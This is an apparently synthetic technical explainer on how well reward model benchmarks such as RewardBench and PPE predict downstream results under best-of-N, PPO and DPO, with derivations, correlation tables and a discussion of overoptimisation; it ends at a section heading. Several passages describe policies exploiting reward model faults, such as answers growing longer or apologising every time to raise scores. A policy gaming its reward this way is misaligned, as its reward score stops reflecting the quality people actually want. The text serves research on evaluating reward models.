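# How the choice of downstream protocol changes reward model evaluation conclusions

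## Reward models, how they are used, and how a benchmark of them is tested

A reward model, usually built from a language model, takes a prompt and an answer and returns a number. Developers want the number to reflect how much people would prefer the answer, or whether the answer is correct. They use reward models in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the stage of training in which a language model learns to give answers that people like, because people can't judge every answer produced in training. They also use them to filter training data and to pick the best of several answers to show a user. The language model whose answers a reward model scores is called the policy.

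Benchmarks have ranked reward models since 2024, when Lambert and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI released RewardBench. A benchmark substitutes for the real test, which is to use the reward model and see how good the resulting answers are. In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) note that in principle only the resulting language model matters, but that training a new one for every candidate reward model is too expensive. A benchmark's value therefore depends on its predictive validity, meaning how well its scores predict the results of using the reward models it ranks.

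Two published measurements of how well benchmark scores predict downstream results have opposite signs. In *RewardBench 2*, the successor to RewardBench, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) used each of 113 reward models to pick the best of 16 answers to questions from standard tests, and found a correlation of 0.87 between benchmark score and the quality of the picks. Frick and colleagues, who built a rival benchmark called Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), instead trained one language model nine times by direct preference optimisation (DPO), each time with a different reward model, and had human voters judge the results. Scores on the first RewardBench correlated negatively with the voters' verdict.

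The two findings concern different benchmarks, so they do not directly contradict each other. But when Malik and colleagues scored 17 of their own reward models on both benchmarks, the two sets of scores correlated at 0.97. This is some evidence that the choice of benchmark does not explain the different findings. It is weaker than it looks, because the scores agreed less closely for reward models from other developers, and all nine reward models in the DPO experiment came from other developers. Nearly everything else differed too, including the policy, how the reward model was used, and who or what judged the result.

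### Training a reward model and measuring its accuracy

The training data consist of preference pairs, each with a prompt $x$, a chosen answer and a rejected answer. The label may come from a person, another language model or an automatic check, so "human preference" labels often don't come directly from people. For example, GPT-4o judged the 270,000 pairs in one of the two data sets that Malik and colleagues trained on.

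The standard way to turn such pairs into scores is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model from 1952 for ranking things by paired comparison. If $r(x,y)$ is the score of answer $y$ to prompt $x$, the probability that a judge prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ is

$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}}.$$

Equal scores give a probability of one half, and a lead of 2 points gives about 0.88. Training adjusts the reward model's weights $\theta$ so as to make the observed choices as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising the loss

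$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\log\left(1 + e^{\,r_\theta(x,\,y_{\text{rejected}}) - r_\theta(x,\,y_{\text{chosen}})}\right)\right].$$

The loss on that pair is about 0.13 if the chosen answer scores 2 points higher and about 2.13 if the rejected answer does, and the larger loss changes the weights more. The formula uses only the difference between two scores for the same prompt. Adding 5 to the score of every answer to one prompt would not change the loss, so nothing in this training makes scores comparable across prompts. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) also covers reward models that score outcomes, score individual reasoning steps, or judge answers by generating text, but the experiments on predictive validity usually use Bradley-Terry reward models.

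A benchmark holds prompts with answers whose order of merit is already known, and counts how often the reward model agrees. One definition, from *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026), covers the common variants. For a set $\mathcal{S}$ of prompts, each with one better answer $y^+$ and $K$ worse answers $y^-_1, \dots, y^-_K$,

$$\text{accuracy}(r) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{S}|}\sum_{\mathcal{S}} \mathbb{1}\left[\,r(x,y^+) > \max_{k} r(x,y^-_k)\right],$$

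where the bracket counts 1 if the inequality holds and 0 if not. With $K=1$ this is pairwise accuracy, the share of pairs in which the preferred answer scores higher, and random scoring reaches 50%. With $K=3$ it is best-of-4 accuracy, the main measure in RewardBench 2, and random scoring reaches 25%. The second is stricter. Suppose a reward model gives the correct answer 2.1 and the three wrong ones 0.3, 1.4 and 2.5. It has two of three pairs right and still fails the best-of-4 item.

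Accuracy of this kind is popular largely because it needs only preference labels and no access to the true quality of an answer. It ignores the size of the score difference, so a lead of 0.01 counts as much as a lead of 10. The answers in a benchmark also come from a mixture of models (20 of them in RewardBench 2), whereas in use a reward model has to separate answers from a single policy, which tend to be similar. Frick and colleagues tried to close that gap in one half of PPE, where each prompt comes with 32 answers sampled from the same language model and checked for correctness.

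### Four ways of using a reward model

All four uses aim at answers with a high reward score. They differ in how they get there.

Best-of-N sampling involves no training. The policy writes $N$ answers to a prompt, the reward model scores each one, and the user receives the highest:

$$y^{*} = \arg\max_{y_j \in \{y_1,\dots,y_N\}} r(x, y_j).$$

A larger $N$ makes the candidates more likely to include a good answer, but also more likely to include an answer with an undeservedly high score, which the selection rule will then pick. PPE tracks both effects by plotting the true quality of the selected answer as the number of candidates rises from 1 to 32.

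Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) is a reinforcement learning method. The policy answers a batch of prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and a small update to the policy's weights makes the answers that did better than expected more probable. The changed policy then answers the next batch, and so on for many rounds. Most versions subtract a penalty for drifting away from the starting policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, so that the aim is

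$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\left(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\right).$$

The KL divergence measures how far the policy's probabilities over answers have moved from their starting values, and the coefficient $\beta$ sets how strongly that movement is penalised. A low $\beta$ allows more overoptimisation, in which the reward model's score keeps rising while true quality stalls or falls.

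Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) runs through the same loop, but the policy writes a group of $G$ answers to each prompt and the update depends on how each answer compares with its group. Yang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *GRRM*, a paper on machine translation, give the quantity that decides the direction and strength of the push on answer $i$:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

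Scores of 1, 2, 3 and 6 become roughly −1.07, −0.53, 0 and 1.60. Scores of 10, 20, 30 and 60 become the same four numbers, so the overall scale of the reward does not affect the result.

DPO in its original form does without a separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues presented it in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) as a way to train a policy on preference pairs with a simple classification loss. The derivation starts from the PPO objective above, whose exact solution is known. As *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) sets out, the best policy for a reward $r$ is

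$$\pi^{*}(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta},$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. Solving for $r$ gives $\beta\log\left(\pi^{*}/\pi_{\text{ref}}\right)$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. In a Bradley-Terry comparison between two answers to the same prompt that term cancels, and what remains is a loss on the policy itself:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)\right].$$

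Here $y_w$ is the chosen answer, $y_l$ the rejected one and $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$.

Reward-labelled DPO reintroduces a reward model as the annotator. In Frick and colleagues' version, the starting policy writes 16 answers to each prompt and the reward model scores them. The top answer becomes $y_w$, an answer at a randomly drawn rank becomes $y_l$, and DPO trains on these pairs. The random ranks are the same for every reward model, so the data sets differ only because of the scoring.

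| Use | Changes the policy's weights? | Answers that the reward model scores | What enters from the scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N | No | $N$ new answers at the time of use | Which answer is highest |
| PPO | Yes | Fresh answers from the policy as it changes | The scores themselves |
| GRPO | Yes | Fresh groups of answers from the policy as it changes | Each score relative to its group |
| Reward-labelled DPO | Yes | One batch from the starting policy, fixed before training | Which answer is chosen and which rejected |

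The third column probably matters most for predictive validity. Under PPO and GRPO, the policy can shift towards kinds of answers that no one anticipated when building the reward model, and the reward model has to score those too. In best-of-N and this form of DPO, it scores only answers generated by the starting policy.

### A downstream protocol as a list of choices

*Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2024) describes roughly the following procedure for testing a benchmark. Researchers train or collect several reward models, measure each one's accuracy on the benchmark, optimise a policy with each one, and measure how good each resulting policy is. The benchmark's predictive validity is the correlation between the reward models' accuracy and the quality of the resulting policies.

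The third and fourth steps together make up the downstream protocol, and every part of it is someone's decision. The experiments behind the two opening findings, along with a PPO experiment from the same RewardBench 2 paper, chose as follows. (Tulu 3 8B SFT is an open model from the Allen Institute that has been through supervised fine-tuning only. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is Meta's more fully trained model of the same size. Chatbot Arena is a website where visitors vote between the answers of two unnamed models, and the Arena score is a rating fitted to those votes.)

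| Choice | Malik and colleagues, best-of-N | Malik and colleagues, PPO | Frick and colleagues, DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward models tested | 113, with a wide range of scores | 17, all with the policy's tokenizer | 9 popular ones with high RewardBench scores |
| Optimisation method | Best-of-N | PPO | Reward-labelled DPO |
| Starting policy | Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu 3 8B SFT | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
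| Prompts | Questions from the seven tests that also measure the outcome | The Tulu 3 8B preference mixture | 7,000 from Chatbot Arena users, 1,000 from two academic test sets |
| Settings | $N=16$ | $\beta=0.05$, best checkpoint kept | 16 answers per prompt, rejected answer at a random rank |
| Outcome measure | Average over seven tests | Average over nine tests | Arena score from 12,190 votes |
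| Statistic | Pearson correlation | Comparison of scores across groups of reward models | Pearson correlation |

PPO is awkward to implement when the reward model and the policy use different tokenizers, so Malik and colleagues could use only reward models that share the policy's tokenizer, which made their PPO sample narrower than their best-of-N sample. The choice of policy also affects whether there is any correlation to find. For best-of-N they tried stronger policies first but dropped them, because too many of the 16 answers were already correct for a good reward model to make much difference. This is a sensible way to get a clear signal, but it means that the 0.87 correlation was measured with a policy that had room for improvement, and it might well be lower for a better one.

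Studies can use the same method with different settings. Wen and colleagues ran PPO with a KL penalty of zero, which lets the policy move much further than a penalty of 0.05 would, so their PPO is a different treatment from the PPO in the RewardBench 2 paper.

The result of a downstream protocol depends on the reward model and on everything else in the table. Wen and colleagues note that one cannot tell from a disappointing policy whether the reward model or the optimisation was at fault. Nor does a good policy show that the reward model was perfectly accurate, since according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) a good policy often does not require one that is. A figure for predictive validity therefore describes a benchmark together with a protocol. Frick and colleagues tie their own figures to the one base model and the one algorithm they used, and add that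 PPO may have "different reward model requirements altogether".

### Pearson and Spearman correlation

The last row of the table is a choice too. Suppose $n$ reward models have benchmark scores $a_1,\dots,a_n$ and downstream results $b_1,\dots,b_n$, with means $\bar a$ and $\bar b$. The Pearson correlation is

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (a_i-\bar a)(b_i-\bar b)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (a_i-\bar a)^2\,\sum_i (b_i-\bar b)^2}}.$$

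It is 1 when the points lie exactly on a rising straight line, −1 on a falling one, and near 0 when there is no linear trend. The Spearman correlation applies the same formula to ranks instead of scores. If no two models tie, and $d_i$ is the difference between model $i$'s two ranks, it simplifies to

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}.$$

Five of the 17 reward models from the PPO experiment, chosen here for contrast, illustrate the calculation. The figures are from Malik and colleagues, with each result's rank in brackets.

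| Reward model | RewardBench 2 score | Best-of-16 result | PPO result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 72.6 (1) | 56.4 (1) | 54.5 (5) |
| B | 69.5 (2) | 54.7 (2) | 56.4 (4) |
| C | 68.0 (3) | 53.8 (3) | 60.4 (2) |
| D | 55.5 (4) | 51.5 (4) | 60.7 (1) |
| E | 49.8 (5) | 48.0 (5) | 60.2 (3) |

Best-of-16 ranks the five reward models in exactly the benchmark's order, so Spearman is 1.0, and Pearson is 0.97. Under PPO the rank differences are 4, 2, 1, 3 and 2. Their squares sum to 34, so $\rho = 1 - 204/120 = -0.7$, and Pearson is −0.73. The benchmark's measured validity for the same five models therefore depends on the protocol. The explanation Malik and colleagues favour is that A and B descend from a different post-trained model than the policy does. However, the negative correlation depends heavily on the choice of these five. Over all 17 reward models, the Pearson correlation between benchmark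 and PPO result is about 0.7, mainly because one very bad reward model did very badly in both.

Spearman correlation is sensitive to small differences that change the ranking. C, D and E finished PPO within half a point of one another, so a little noise could have put them in any order. Across the possible orders, Spearman ranges from −0.6 to −1.0, while Pearson stays between −0.70 and −0.78. Pearson is sensitive to outliers, as the one very bad reward model shows. It is not always clear which of the two a paper reports. The figure captions of Frick and colleagues describe Pearson correlations between rankings of models, but Pearson's formula applied to ranks gives the Spearman correlation.

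Neither number directly measures how well a developer would do by picking the top reward model on a leaderboard. Wen and colleagues add a statistic that comes closer, the mean reciprocal rank. In each comparison, the policy trained or selected with the most accurate reward model is ranked among all the policies, and the reciprocal of its rank is averaged across repeated comparisons. In the five-model example, A has the highest benchmark accuracy, and its reciprocal rank is 1 under best-of-16 and 1/5 under PPO.

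## A simulated true reward: accuracy predicts best-of-N better than PPO

Human votes on a policy's answers cost money and vary from voter to voter. A simulation avoids both problems by treating one reward model's scores, called the gold reward, as the true preference. Researchers optimise a policy with a different reward model, the proxy, and measure the result by the gold reward. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) introduced this set-up in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* to study how optimisation goes wrong. Wen and colleagues used it to test whether a reward model's accuracy predicts the outcome. They ran best-of-N and PPO with the same reward models, starting policy and prompts, so their experiment isolates the effect of the optimisation method better than most.

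### Ten reward models that take turns as the truth

Wen and colleagues gathered about 112,000 preference pairs from eight public data sets and trained ten reward models on them, all starting from Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The training sets differed only in the share of pairs with flipped labels, which marked the worse answer as chosen. Each reward model then served in turn as the gold reward, with the other nine as proxies. This gives 90 gold-proxy pairs, which are not independent because they all come from the same ten models. A proxy's accuracy is the share of RewardBench answer pairs that it ranks in the same order as the gold reward does.

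The 2,733 distinct prompts in RewardBench were also used for optimisation, with Llama-3-8B-Instruct as the starting policy. Best-of-N used $N = 1,280$, far above the 16 or 32 of most other experiments, which meant scoring nearly 35 million answers. PPO ran without a KL penalty.

Their outcome measure is the normalised drop ratio. Let $J^*(\pi)$ be the average gold score of a policy's answers, $\pi_0$ the starting policy, $\pi$ the policy optimised with the proxy, and $\pi^*$ the policy optimised with the gold reward itself under identical settings. Then

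$$\text{NDR} = \frac{J^*(\pi)-J^*(\pi_0)}{J^*(\pi^*)-J^*(\pi_0)}.$$

If the starting policy scores 1.0, the policy optimised with the gold reward scores 3.0 and the policy optimised with the proxy scores 2.2, the ratio is 0.6. Despite the name, higher is better, and a negative value means that optimisation made the policy worse. Dividing makes results comparable across gold rewards with different scales, but it also makes the ratio unstable when optimising with the gold reward gains little. This may be one reason Wen and colleagues saw more extreme values under PPO.

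| Correlation of accuracy with outcome | Best-of-N | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Spearman | 0.753 | 0.610 |
| Pearson | 0.752 | 0.640 |
| Mean reciprocal rank | 0.633 | 0.517 |

Accuracy is a useful predictor of policy quality under both best-of-N and PPO, but a better one under best-of-N. Wen and colleagues attribute this difference to best-of-N being more local and stable, while PPO optimises more aggressively. Under either method, proxies with similar accuracy still produced policies of quite different quality.

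The gap between best-of-N and PPO depends on the answers used to measure accuracy. When Wen and colleagues replaced RewardBench's answers with answers sampled from a single model, they got the following Spearman correlations.

| Source of the test answers | Best-of-N | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| RewardBench's own (several models) | 0.753 | 0.610 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.703 | 0.527 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.680 | 0.580 |
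| Qwen2-7B | 0.680 | 0.603 |
| Llama-3-8B (the policy itself) | 0.644 | 0.648 |

Accuracy predicts best-of-N results better than PPO results in four of the five rows. In the last row, where the answers come from the policy itself, the gap disappears. Accuracy on these answers was the worst of the five predictors of best-of-N results, although one might expect it to be the best.

Another result in the same paper makes the size of the gap uncertain. To study the KL penalty, Wen and colleagues ran PPO again with the same reward models and four penalty levels. With the penalty at zero, as in the main experiment, the Spearman correlation was 0.484 rather than 0.610, and they do not explain the change. This 0.13 difference is almost as large as the 0.14 gap between best-of-N and PPO. Repeated runs would show how much of it is chance. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, a 2025 simulation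 that also uses PPO and a gold reward, reports most of its results over eight random seeds.

| KL penalty | Spearman | Mean reciprocal rank |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.484 | 0.516 |
| 0.01 | 0.501 | 0.495 |
| 0.05 | 0.669 | 0.396 |
| 0.10 | 0.627 | 0.375 |

Spearman correlation rises as the penalty increases to 0.05, which fits the explanation that accuracy predicts the results of gentle optimisation better than those of aggressive optimisation. But the mean reciprocal rank falls throughout. With a penalty, accuracy ordered the policies better overall but was a worse guide to the single best one. Wen and colleagues suggest that the penalty limits how far a good reward model can outperform the others.

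### Test items that suit one method and not the other

RewardBench sorts its prompts into categories, so Wen and colleagues could check whether accuracy in one category predicts the outcome in the same category. The table gives the Spearman correlation for the matching category, followed by the category whose accuracy predicted the outcome best.

| Outcome measured on | Best-of-N, same category | Best-of-N, best predictor | PPO, same category | PPO, best predictor |
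|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 0.529 | Hard chat, 0.682 | 0.349 | Safety, 0.611 |
| Hard chat | 0.682 | Hard chat, 0.682 | 0.484 | Safety, 0.576 |
| Code | 0.717 | Code, 0.717 | 0.527 | Code, 0.527 |
| Maths | 0.610 | Maths, 0.610 | 0.145 | Safety, 0.313 |
| Safety | 0.687 | Hard chat, 0.705 | 0.533 | Safety, 0.533 |

The two protocols differ most on maths. Accuracy on maths prompts was the best of the five predictors of maths results under best-of-N and the worst under PPO. The likely reason is that best-of-N treats each prompt separately, so only the reward model's scores for that prompt matter. PPO trains one set of weights on all the prompts together, so what the policy learns from chat or safety prompts can also change its maths answers. A developer choosing a reward model to pick maths solutions could sensibly consult a maths benchmark, but this experiment gives little reason to do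 so for mixed PPO training. These results are measured by the gold reward's scores, however, and a maths answer that scores well may still be wrong.

Changing the wording of the benchmark prompts had a similar effect. Wen and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite a growing share of them, either keeping the meaning or substituting a new prompt of the same category, and left the downstream test prompts unchanged. Paraphrasing had little effect on the correlation for best-of-N, but for PPO the Spearman correlation fell steadily as the share of rewritten prompts grew. This matters because developers rarely train on exactly the prompts in a benchmark.

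The most predictive answer pairs also differ between the two methods. For each prompt, Wen and colleagues ranked a pool of answers by gold score, divided them into bins, and built test sets by drawing the chosen and rejected answers from different bins. Pairs of a middling and a poor answer best predicted best-of-N results, while pairs of a top and a middling answer best predicted PPO results. They again attribute the difference to PPO optimising harder. As training pushes the policy towards answers with high gold scores, the proxy increasingly has to distinguish good answers from very good ones, and its ability to identify poor answers stops mattering.

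Accuracy predicted the results of both methods slightly better when the test set had more answers per prompt. With five answers instead of two, the Spearman correlation rose from 0.635 to 0.656 for best-of-N and from 0.642 to 0.671 for PPO. On these test sets, too, accuracy predicted PPO as well as it predicted best-of-N. When the number of pairwise comparisons to annotate was fixed, extra answers still helped for best-of-N but gave no significant advantage for PPO.

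### Overoptimisation and distance from the starting policy

The claim that PPO optimises harder requires a measure of how hard a method optimises. Gao and colleagues studied this with a gold reward model of 6 billion parameters, which labelled 100,000 answer pairs, and proxies of 3 million to 3 billion parameters trained on its labels. As they optimised a policy against a proxy, the proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and later fell. One example is the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Among 10 answers, the one with the highest proxy score was "A sponge", with a gold score of 0.48. Among 100 answers, it was a description of a tornado, with a much higher proxy score and a gold score of −0.34. Gold scores for single questions are erratic, and this one recovered to 0.55 with 30,000 candidates, but averages over many questions show the rise and fall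 clearly.

Let $s$ be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the starting one. Gao and colleagues found that these curves fit the gold score:

$$R_{\text{best-of-N}}(s) = s\,(\alpha - \beta s), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(s) = s\,(\alpha' - \beta' \log s).$$

The coefficients $\alpha$ and $\alpha'$ describe how fast the gold score rises at first, and $\beta$ and $\beta'$ describe how strongly overoptimisation lowers it. The best-of-N curve peaks at $s=\alpha/2\beta$. Its form was chosen from data with up to 1,000 candidates, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000. Larger proxies and more training data gave higher gold scores.

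For best-of-N there is a simple formula for the KL divergence. Rank all the answers that the policy might give by proxy score, and let $u$ be the fraction that score below the winner. For a single random answer $u$ is uniform between 0 and 1. For the best of $N$ it has density $Nu^{N-1}$, and the KL divergence between the two distributions is

$$\int_0^1 N u^{N-1}\log\left(N u^{N-1}\right)du = \log N - \frac{N-1}{N}.$$

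With natural logarithms, this gives 2.77 − 0.94 = 1.84 for $N=16$, 3.47 − 0.97 = 2.50 for $N=32$, and 6.16 for the 1,280 candidates in the experiment with flipped labels. So accuracy still predicted best-of-N performance well at a much greater distance than best-of-16 reaches.

The formula assumes that the policy almost never writes the same answer twice. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the formula is in general only an upper bound on the true divergence. If a policy has only two possible answers, both equally likely, the true divergence can't exceed log 2, or 0.69, but the formula gives 1.84 at $N=16$ and grows without limit. The formula is accurate when $N^2$ times the probability of the likeliest answer is far below 1. Long answers usually meet that condition, but stock refusals to unsafe prompts may not.

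The formula depends only on $N$, so all ten reward models moved the policy about equally far under best-of-N. Under PPO, the distance depends on the training run and the rewards, which adds variation that accuracy doesn't measure. This is probably part of why best-of-N results are easier to predict.

A larger KL divergence does not show that PPO optimises harder, though. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning needs far more KL than best-of-N for the same amount of optimisation or overoptimisation, so they advise against comparing methods by KL. When they plotted gold score against proxy score, the two methods looked much more alike, and reinforcement learning reached a higher peak gold score. A fair test of Wen and colleagues' explanation would compare best-of-N and PPO at equal proxy scores.

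### What accuracy would imply if errors were pure noise

Wen and colleagues also worked out how accuracy and overoptimisation would be related in the simplest case, where the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise:

$$r = r^* + z,\qquad r^*\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma_r^2),\qquad z\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2).$$

An answer with a high proxy score then owes it partly to quality and partly to luck. By a standard result for normal variables, which Gao and colleagues prove in this context, answers with proxy score $c$ have an average gold score of $d\,c$, where

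$$d=\frac{\sigma_r^2}{\sigma_r^2+\sigma^2}.$$

So $d$ is the share of the proxy gain that is real.

For accuracy, take two random answers to a prompt. Their gold scores differ by $D^*$, with variance $2\sigma_r^2$, and their proxy scores by $D$, with variance $2(\sigma_r^2+\sigma^2)$. The covariance of the two differences is $2\sigma_r^2$, so their correlation is $\sqrt d$. The proxy orders the pair correctly if $D$ and $D^*$ have the same sign. After rescaling, one can write $D^*$ as $U$ and $D$ as $\sqrt d\,U+\sqrt{1-d}\,V$, where $U$ and $V$ are independent standard normal variables. The point $(U,V)$ is equally likely to lie in any direction from the origin. The signs differ only if it falls in one of two opposite wedges, each with angle $\arccos\sqrt d$, out of a full circle of $2\pi$. Hence

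$$\text{accuracy} = 1-\frac{\arccos\sqrt d}{\pi} = \frac12+\frac{\arcsin\sqrt d}{\pi}.$$

Wen and colleagues solve the integral for this relation numerically, but it has this closed form. If signal and noise have equal variance, $d$ is 0.5 and accuracy is 0.75.

The same assumptions give the normalised drop ratio for best-of-N. Let $m_N$ be the average maximum of $N$ standard normal draws. Selecting by the gold reward gains $\sigma_r m_N$ on average. Selecting by the proxy gains $\sqrt{\sigma_r^2+\sigma^2}\;m_N$ in proxy score, and a share $d$ of that is gold reward, which equals $\sigma_r\sqrt d\,m_N$. Dividing this by the gain from selecting by the gold reward gives $\sqrt d$ for every $N$.

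| Accuracy | Real share of the proxy gain, $d$ | Normalised drop ratio, $\sqrt d$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.31 |
| 0.70 | 0.35 | 0.59 |
| 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.81 |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.95 |

Wen and colleagues' best-of-N results contradict this model, under which a benchmark would need to report only accuracy. The model predicts that reward models with equal accuracy do equally well and that more optimisation never lowers the gold score. Neither prediction held, and some reward models were well off the predicted curve. The gold score hardly fell as $N$ grew when the gold reward model was trained on unflipped labels, but when 15% of its training labels were flipped, the score fell noticeably for nearly all proxies, including some about as accurate as proxies in the first case.

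Independent normal noise can't produce such a fall. Gao and colleagues attribute most of it to extremal Goodhart, named after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. Suppose longer answers are always better in the reward model's training data. The model learns to reward length, and optimisation then produces answers longer than any in that data, for which the rule no longer holds. Average accuracy on ordinary answers is a poor measure of such errors, because they occur among the few answers that optimisation selects. *Whether or Where?* (2026) proposes a tail diagnostic for best-of-N, to be run as an audit before deployment and verified against independent ground truth.

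### Maths answers and reward models that people actually use

Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, ran a comparable test without artificial faults. They took 14 published reward models and tested them on maths problems, where the correctness of the final answer can stand in for the true reward. For each reward model they fitted Gao's best-of-N curve to the true score, giving $f$, and to the score that the reward model reported, giving $g$. The degree of overoptimisation is the area between the curves relative to the area under the first,

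$$\gamma = \frac{\int_0^k |f(x)-g(x)|\,dx}{\int_0^k f(x)\,dx},$$

where $k$ is the largest distance measured, reached with 1,024 candidates. A $\gamma$ of zero means that the reward model's score tracks the true one throughout.

Reward models with a lower $\gamma$ gave better results with both best-of-64 and PPO. The link with best-of-64 partly follows from how $\gamma$ is computed, which uses best-of-N runs on the same problems. The link with PPO is more informative, with a squared Pearson correlation $r^2$ above 0.7, although the PPO runs covered only ten reward models for one policy and nine for the other.

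Measuring $\gamma$ for one reward model takes over 500,000 model calls, so Kim and colleagues looked for a benchmark that could predict it with fewer calls. They compared 16 ways of building one from the same maths problems. The table shows five of them, with $r^2$ between benchmark score and $\gamma$ for each of the two policies.

| Chosen answers | Rejected answers | Scoring rule | MetaMATH-Mistral-7B | Llama-3-8B-Instruct |
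|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human solution | GPT-4 without RLHF (as in RewardBench) | One pair | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| GPT-4o rewrite of the human solution | One, from varied models | One pair | 0.82 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o rewrite of the human solution | Nine, from varied models | Chosen must beat all nine | 0.94 | 0.80 |
| Three, from varied models | Three, from varied models | Every chosen must beat every rejected | 0.94 | 0.84 |
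| Three, from varied models | Three, from varied models | Average over the nine pairs | 0.89 | 0.71 |

RewardBench's maths design predicted almost nothing. Human solutions averaged 219 tokens, compared with 407 for GPT-4o's step-by-step versions, and the unaligned GPT-4 answers also tended to be long. A reward model could therefore separate the human solutions from the GPT-4 answers by length or style without checking the maths. The differences between benchmark designs are much larger than any difference between best-of-N and PPO in the flipped-label experiment, so a low correlation can come from a poor benchmark as easily as from an unpredictable protocol.

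Kim and colleagues found that strict scoring, of the same kind as best-of-4 accuracy, predicted best-of-N well and PPO less well. They suggest that best-of-N depends on precise ranking, while PPO mainly needs a stable learning signal. The finding agrees in direction with that of Wen and colleagues. It comes from reward models with natural faults and from PPO with a KL penalty of 0.05 or 0.08.

They also report that the benchmark designs most closely correlated with $\gamma$ were not the best predictors of PPO results. One design with an $r^2$ near 0.9 for $\gamma$ had an $r^2$ of 0.74 for PPO, while another exceeded 0.83 for PPO. They interpret this as Goodhart's law applied to benchmarks. But the corresponding PPO correlations are about 0.86 and 0.91, and such a small difference across at most ten reward models is weak evidence for that conclusion.

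Later simulations with a gold reward show that the amount of overoptimisation depends on the reward model and the training method. In *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025), which used PPO and proxies of 0.8 to 2.7 billion parameters, most existing methods overoptimised. *APLOT* (2025) proposes a training method for reward models and tests it with best-of-N up to a KL of 5, or about 400 candidates. The gold score of the answers its reward model picked rose over the whole range.

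### Flipped labels produce one kind of fault

The main weakness of the experiment with ten reward models is the way it makes them differ. If people prefer one answer to another with probability $p$, and a share $\alpha$ of labels is flipped at random, the labels favour that answer with probability

$$\tfrac12+(1-2\alpha)\left(p-\tfrac12\right).$$

For any $\alpha$ below one half, this probability stays on the same side of 50% as $p$. With $p=0.9$ and 15% of labels flipped, it is 0.78. Random flips therefore make the right preference harder to learn from limited data, without reversing it.

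Reward models in use also have systematic faults. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes one that had learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies. Best-of-N can exploit such a fault only when one of the candidates apologises, whereas PPO can train the policy to apologise every time. The gap between the two methods may therefore be wider for real reward models than for ones with flipped labels. Other faults appear when someone rewords or reformats the input, and correcting them seems to help downstream. Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025), in *reWordBench*, report that their more robust reward models led to better answers than a standard one in up to 59% of comparisons.

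The simulation also can't reveal any fault that all ten reward models share, and they started from the same language model and trained on the same pairs. If all of them overrate long answers, the gold reward does too, and length counts as quality. Gao and colleagues name correlation between reward models as a reason such simulations might not carry over to real settings. The usual precaution, as *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) explains, is to make the gold reward model much larger than the proxies so that they can't fully reproduce it, just as no reward model fully captures human preferences. In the flipped-label experiment, the gold and proxy models were the same size.

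Even a flawless experiment of this kind may overstate how much accuracy matters for training. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for best-of-N but can do worse in RLHF than a less accurate one, for reasons involving the variance of its scores.

Wen and colleagues also varied the reward models in other ways, but only with best-of-N. In one test the reward models came from Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, and in another the reward models were trained on between one tenth and all of the data. Accuracy predicted the outcome much less well in the second test, possibly because those reward models were too alike. They also compared the RewardBench scores of published reward models with GPT-4o's ratings of best-of-32 answers, and found a positive but uneven relationship. The PPO figure of 0.610 is based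 on flipped labels alone.

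## Nine reward models, one DPO recipe and Chatbot Arena voters

A simulated true reward does not show whether people would like the resulting answers. Frick and colleagues tested this with Chatbot Arena visitors, using the nine policies they had trained by reward-labelled DPO. Over six days in September 2024, visitors cast 12,190 blind votes comparing these policies and three unaltered Llama models.

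The nine reward models had 7 to 340 billion parameters. Frick and colleagues chose popular, recent, general-purpose models with high scores on the first RewardBench because they expected these to be the hardest to tell apart. Two of the nine, the Athene models, come partly from the same researchers as the PPE benchmark. The voters didn't know which policy they were judging, so this overlap can't have swayed them directly.

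### From 128,000 answers to nine policies

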